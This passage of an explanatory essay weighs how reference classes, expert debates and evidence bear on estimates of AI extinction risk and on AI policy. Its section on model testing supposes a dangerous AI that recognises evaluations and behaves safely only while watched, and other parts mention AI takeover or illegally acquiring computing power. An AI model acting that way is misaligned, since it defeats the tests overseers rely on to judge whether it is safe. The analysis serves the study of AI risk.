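| Uniform or Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for inventions | About 2 |

The fourth row comes from his work on AI incidents. If every AI company, patent or publication counts as a separate system with an independent risk, the estimate is one or two orders of magnitude higher than if AI counts as a single invention.

The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is not a confidence interval, because one person chose the classes and another class could fall outside the range. The range also cannot settle the disagreement in the forecasting tournament, because the median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% both lie between Freitas-Groff's two means.

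Reference classes help show what an extreme estimate of AI risk has to assume. Freitas-Groff points out that only the record of humans and megafauna gives a probability of extinction well above 1 in 6, apart from product recalls, which rarely involve anything like a catastrophe. An estimate of 50% therefore needs either that comparison or an argument specific to AI. To put the risk below 1 in 10,000, someone has to treat AI as an accidental hazard like an asteroid, or reject all the classes.

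Freitas-Groff also concludes that concern about AI doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. His figures support this if AI belongs in any of the classes. Even the average for known threats, 0.0054%, implies more than 400,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The estimate for the species class is 1,200 times higher, and which of the two better fits AI depends largely on whether a superhuman AI would pursue goals that conflict with people's survival. Counting more asteroids or extinct mammals cannot answer that question.

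## The dispute over which past cases AI resembles

Freitas-Groff averaged over several classes of past case, but many people who argue about AI defend one class and reject the others, or deny that any class fits. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about this since at least 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation was similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson replied that even this kind of claim has a record, which could be checked by collecting past predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before them and counting how many came true.

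Yudkowsky replied that anyone who invents such a reference class already has a good idea of what it will show. No list of these predictions existed, so whoever compiled one would also have to decide which to include. Kahneman's textbook group had a much easier task because it could ask a curriculum expert how similar groups had done.

### Four jumps in growth

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI in 2008. Hanson grouped AI with the rare occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. He counted perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump might be overdue. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he also wrote that the switches to farming and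 industry each took much less time than the previous economy needed to double.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, quotes the doubling times behind the argument. The last column below compares each with the one before.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunters | Population | 230,000 years | 148 times |
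| Farmers | Population | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | The economy | 15 years | 57 times |

Hanson forecast that after the next jump the economy would take between a week and a month to double. The geometric mean of the three speed-ups is 131, which would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about six weeks. But three cases are too few for a precise forecast. If the next speed-up is exchangeable with these, the 95% prediction interval for the new doubling time, calculated as for the hospital's five analogues, runs from about 21 hours to more than five years. The width of this interval supports a complaint by Yudkowsky, quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, that people who rely on a single reference class claim to know too much.

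The quantity that doubles also changes from row to row. A commenter on *The Outside View's Domain* compared the argument to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from the last four winners, after measuring the feet of other people from the winners' countries.

Hanson's reference class matters for safety because farming and industry spread widely, and neither let one small group take over the world. Hanson thinks this was because people could copy each other's methods. He put the chance that a single hand-written AI program would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10%.

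Hanson also offered a closer analogue, a team led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart in the 1960s that built computer tools and used them to build better ones. The team invented the mouse and in 1968 demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people had them. Hanson argued that if any group could have improved itself into a dominant position, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people, more than a small team can supply. Yudkowsky thought the two cases differed in how quickly a system's output improves the system itself. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not make them smarter, whereas an AI that improved its own intelligence would then be better at improving it further.

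### Shared patterns and shared causes

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a record predicts a new case only if the same causes produce both. He distinguished three situations. Engineers who understand every part of a moon rocket can calculate its path before anyone has flown one. People planning their Christmas shopping should look at how long it took in previous years. When something new has new causes, neither method works, and the best anyone can do is take what he called the "weak inside view", which means imagining the causes and drawing loose conclusions where the argument is very one-sided.

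Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Some futurists extended the trend past the point where machines would be far more intelligent than people. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much.

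Yudkowsky then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth jumps did not continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which in a mixture prior means giving his own reference class only 50% to 75% of the weight. His estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover therefore can't come mainly from the class. If the series has at least a 25% chance of breaking, the chance of a takeover after a break must be below 4% for the total to stay below 1%. Four growth jumps provide no evidence about what happens when the pattern fails, so Hanson must have based that part of the estimate on his view of how innovation works.

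Yudkowsky struggled to think of a historical case in which an extrapolated trend had clashed with reasoning about its causes. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, gives one. For decades, chips performed each step of a calculation faster and faster, and anyone extending the trend would have expected this to continue. Considering the heat that chips give off would instead have led them to expect the speedup to stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004.

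The case is less clear than it first seems, because the chip industry's own reports had warned of a possible barrier between 2003 and 2005. A researcher working with Muehlhauser later checked those reports, but he found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop there. The engineers had identified the right cause but weren't confident enough in it to lower their targets for later chips, which remained far too high.

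### Concepts that have worked before

Hanson argued in his defence that explanations are too easy to invent, so analysts should test a new concept on familiar subjects, where they can find out whether it is useful, before applying it to something remote like superhuman AI. He took his concepts from economists who had studied growth and innovation for decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely devised his own, and few other people had used them.

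Untested concepts deserve less weight, but economists tested theirs on innovations that people made and copied. Those cases are themselves a reference class, and AI might not belong to it. For example, a theory about how ideas spread among human researchers may stop working if those researchers are no longer the main source of new ideas.

Some of Hanson's concepts also imply predictions that people can check now. He argued that farming spread peacefully enough to leave many winners because information leaked. If rival developers match each advance in AI within months, one project will struggle to get far ahead, and farming becomes a better comparison. If one developer's lead keeps growing, Yudkowsky's comparison with the first humans, who left other apes far behind, looks better.

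Neither man's method led him to identify the technology that came next. They discussed two main routes to machine intelligence, writing programs by hand and copying human brains in software, and Hanson thought the copies were more likely to come first. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, which fit neither description well.

### Reference class tennis

In 2010 a contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing as taw, proposed a reference class that gave the opposite forecast. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* recounts taw's argument that belief in an AI "singularity" belongs with all the other beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and that people should dismiss it because none of the others had come true.

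If the class had 100 members and all had failed, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior would still give the next one a 0.5% chance, and the rule of three would exclude only chances above 3%. Which cases belong in the class is also open to dispute. In the discussion that followed, a commenter in *Meta question here* redefined the class as enormous changes in society. Many of those have happened, and several depended on better ways to process and spread information, as AI would.

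The two definitions differ because taw counted predictions and the commenter counted events. Almost everyone who predicted a new world may have been wrong, even though farming and industry did create new worlds that hardly anyone had predicted. The record of failed predictions is a good reason to give little weight to someone's belief in a singularity, but a much weaker reason to ignore the evidence they offer for it.

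Yudkowsky complained that Hanson and taw were playing "reference class tennis". He proposed his own class with two members, the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution, which suggested that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. But he thought it would become clear only afterwards which comparison was right. If one AI suddenly took over, people would say it had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had resembled farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the excitement to the biblical prophecies of Daniel.

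He also went back to the experiments that had given the outside view its reputation. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they usually finished. In another, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, and people who made no such plans expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished three days early. These results show that people should trust their own records when they repeat a familiar task, but not that a forecaster who has compared AI with farming should then ignore arguments about AI.

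Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the argument, and had engaged with Yudkowsky's case in far more detail than most people. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to stop the argument, but thought one of his posts had, by treating any appeal to special features of AI as an excuse. Hanson also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. *Multitudinous outside views*, an online essay, illustrates this with the example of estimating how long a certain ruler will live. A forecaster might start with dictators, then narrow the class to dictators of small countries, and then to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme. That last class has only one member. Each step adds a belief about causes, so the outside view gradually becomes an inside view.

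*The Outside View's Domain* argues that two people who favor different reference classes have no way to settle their dispute, whereas two people who disagree about causes can at least look for a test. Its last speech makes the good counterargument that arguing about causes may only help people agree on something foolish, and that either of two conflicting reference classes might still be more accurate than the best causal story.

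### Several outside views, or none

Muehlhauser advises combining several reference classes and then adjusting the result for anything specific to the case. To predict which restaurant they will like in a strange city, a visitor might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and their general liking for Asian food. If the visitor has just eaten a miracle fruit, which makes sour things taste sweet for about an hour, none of that information is much use and the forecast should change. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to avoid implying that only one class is legitimate.

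People who combine models successfully, such as election forecasters, usually learn from repeated results how much weight to give each model. Nobody can do that for superhuman AI. Suppose the estimated chance of a sudden takeover is zero using taw's class, 1% using Hanson's and 50% using Yudkowsky's. Equal weights produce a combined estimate of about 17%, while weights of 60%, 35% and 5% produce about 3%. Combining the classes makes the disagreement easier to see, since each person has to state their weights, but it does not resolve it.

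The standard Bayesian way to average models assumes that exactly one of them is right. A comment on the essay cites research in which a method that also allowed for mixtures of models predicted better in tests. AI could easily resemble a mixture of past cases, for instance if businesses adopt it as slowly as they adopted electricity but it competes with people as a new species would. Someone who splits the risk into steps can use a different reference class for each step, as the hospital did with its agent.

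Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, went further and recommended that people stop using the term. He had heard it applied to reference classes, trends, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, deference to experts and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI progress appeared on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The rest drew credibility from the success of reference-class forecasting in experiments.

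One reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving up those words. The reviewer said that avoiding a word for a while can help people notice what they mean by it, but that this doesn't justify a permanent ban, and had found that telling others to "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse. Another commenter agreed that the term made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was, but still wanted a word for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms. Kokotajlo accepted that asking people to be more specific was a sensible, milder rule, but stood by his original one.

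The milder rule clears up much of the earlier argument. Hanson's four growth jumps are an analogy, or a trend with very few points. Without a count of cases, taw's class is close to a feeling that the idea sounds like a doomsday cult. Neither is much like a table of measured costs for 355 railway projects.

### Can such a number justify a law?

The dispute matters to governments because some people want to restrict AI development based on these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a state which limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

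They accept that the fit of a reference class is always a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of past accidents, which is good enough for insurance. The risks of political events are harder to estimate, and the risk of extinction by AI is harder still. The comparisons people have proposed, such as extinct animals and the industrial revolution, provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory like the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones.

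Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about personal records on an example. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so exaggerates very small risks. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the average difference between F and G is proportional to ε², where ε is G's minimum of 0.01. The number of forecasts needed to detect this difference grows as 1/ε⁴, which is about a hundred million for this value of ε. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶, which is about a trillion. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

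That is too strong, because in their example F and G forecast different events. Most of the hundred million forecasts are needed to average out the luck of who got which questions. If both answered the same questions, much of that luck would cancel, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. Of those, only the thousand or so about events with a probability below 1% would matter. The exaggeration that worries them most is also the easiest to expose, because by the rule of three, someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events will look wrong after about 300 of them, none of which happens.

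But skill at forecasting those 300 events would imply skill at forecasting AI extinction only if the events resembled it closely enough. The argument about records therefore depends on the argument about reference classes, which is the stronger of the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that happens, which could lead uncertain forecasters to answer near the top of their range. This last point is less of a problem than it seems, because scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. The mean is the right figure for a decision,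 though it can be well above the median, as it was for the hospital's five analogues.

### Replies from forecasters and readers

Defenders of forecasting reply that all policymakers have to predict, with or without numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but one that nobody can score. Changes in a forecast can be useful even if its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions.

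The Ukraine question had a deadline and a clear answer, and forecasters could follow the build-up to war in the news. Forecasters estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 have fewer such signs to follow. Numbers can also be as ambiguous as words. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Many people who work on the subject would call that figure alarming.

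Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Several readers of their essay pointed out that the risk could also be high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure about restrictions if nobody can estimate it. These readers wanted policies that would also work if the risk turned out to be high. In their footnotes, Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection by arguing that people who want to limit others' freedom have to prove their case, so possible exaggeration matters more than possible underestimation. This principle is about who has the burden of proof, and it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

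Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also draws on the past, likening AI to electricity and the internet and rejecting the picture of AI as a separate species. This is consistent with their earlier essay, which allowed past breakthroughs to inform qualitative judgements. But anyone who uses that comparison to argue against restrictions is also choosing a reference class, and should explain that choice too.

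By November 2026 they had set out a broader position with a third researcher in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change. They favour many different defences against AI risks, and think the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the feedback that Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team lacked, and plan to test for it regularly. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

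### What uneventful years can show

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an online essay, argues that more evidence of the usual kind will never make the estimates converge. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable people with different theories would arrive at about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because each new observation of an orbit narrows the estimate. With AI, both an optimist and a pessimist would expect a year without catastrophe. The likelihood ratio between their theories is therefore close to one, so such a year barely changes what either believes.

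Whether that is true depends on what the pessimist expected. Suppose you are undecided between a theory that AI is safe and one that gives it a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Ten years without one should lower your belief in the dangerous theory from 50% to 45%, and 50 years should lower it to 27%. But if the dangerous theory predicts trouble only after AI becomes more capable than people, quiet years before then should not lower your belief in it. The hospital had the same difficulty with the agent that slowly corrupts backups. The essay's claim holds for theories in which the danger stays hidden until late, including many that people worry about most.

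The essay also uses the mathematics of computer programs to show how far two estimates could differ. It treats each person's theory of the world as a programming language. An explanation's initial plausibility halves with each extra bit needed to write it in that language. Suppose that dangerous futures take ten fewer bits to describe than safe ones in the first person's language, and ten more in the second person's. The starting odds are then about 1,000 to 1 in favour of danger for the first person and 1,000 to 1 against for the second. If the dangerous theories imply a 50% chance of catastrophe and the safe ones 0.1%, the first person's estimate is about 50% and the second's is 0.15%. The second person would need evidence favouring the dangerous theories by a factor of about a million to reach the first person's starting odds.

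This is an upper limit on the gap, and nobody has measured the gap itself. Any explanation that is short in one language can be translated into the other, so the gap cannot exceed the length that translation adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, sceptics and concerned participants could each summarize the other side's arguments well. This suggests that the two sides share more concepts than the example assumes, although people can summarize an argument without finding it simple.

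The essay also argues that no finite observation can confirm the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because a recovery might always come later. Any practical test for such a loss will therefore misclassify some futures. This is a good objection to vague definitions of existential catastrophe, but it hardly applies to a question like whether every human will be dead by 2100.

### Tests that could separate the theories

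Besides counting uneventful years, researchers can test AI models in situations where a safe system and a dangerous one would act differently. Suppose a safe AI would break the rules in 10% of such tests, and an AI with dangerous goals would do so in 60%. Someone who initially put the probability that an AI is dangerous at 50% should lower it to 31% if the AI follows the rules in one test, or raise it to 86% if the AI breaks them.

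These figures assume that the AI can't tell it is being tested. If a dangerous AI recognised nine tests in ten and behaved like a safe one in those, it would break the rules in only 15% of tests. A clean result would lower the probability that the AI is dangerous only from 50% to 49%, and a violation would raise it to 60%. Clean tests would be almost as uninformative as quiet years, so making tests harder to recognise could help more than running many more tests.

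People may also disagree about what a result means. In the essay's example, a new model discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI is becoming more powerful than its developers can handle, and raises their estimate of the danger. Another thinks the scare will push governments to regulate in time, and lowers theirs. Their estimates are now further apart, and if most new facts have this effect, they may never agree.

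The essay proposes that the two sides choose an early warning sign in advance, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own, and agree which way it should shift both their estimates. The proposal is sensible, but participants in the 2023 project had already looked for such signs, and one of the best seemed likely to close only about 5% of the gap. Such tests provide evidence about what an AI can do and will try to do, but no test of a model can settle how well society would respond.

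### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue about what AI resembles are often having several arguments at once, and evidence can settle only some of them.

| What people disagree about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How quickly do rival developers copy an advance in AI? | Measurement |
| Causes | Would an AI that improves itself spread its benefits as farming did? | Tests that both sides interpret the same way beforehand |
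| The burden of proof | Must critics show that AI is dangerous, or developers that it is safe? | A political decision |
| The purpose of the number | Is the estimate meant to guide research or to justify a law? | Naming the decision first |

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about causes, so further study of ancient growth rates would not have done much to settle their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with their critics is largely about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom, whereas drug regulation requires a company to show that its product is acceptably safe before selling it. The case for regulating AI like a drug is stronger for irreversible harms.

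How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on what it is used for. Suppose a government values preventing extinction at $1 million for each of eight billion people, and is considering a policy that would cut the risk by a tenth. If the policy costs $10 billion, it is worth adopting at any risk above 1 in 80,000, which is below Freitas-Groff's entire range. If it costs $10 trillion, the risk has to be above 1.25%. The policy would then be worth adopting on the median AI expert's estimate of 3% but not on the median superforecaster's 0.38%, so the government would have to decide which estimate to trust.

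This calculation requires an estimate of what the policy would change, which a probability of doom alone doesn't provide. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noted that astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. An estimate of 1% might mean that AI is harmless, or that people will work very hard to make it so. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would increase the risk. If they are right, even a very high estimate would not justify restrictions. If they are wrong, a restriction that imposes little burden could be worthwhile even though the estimate is unreliable.
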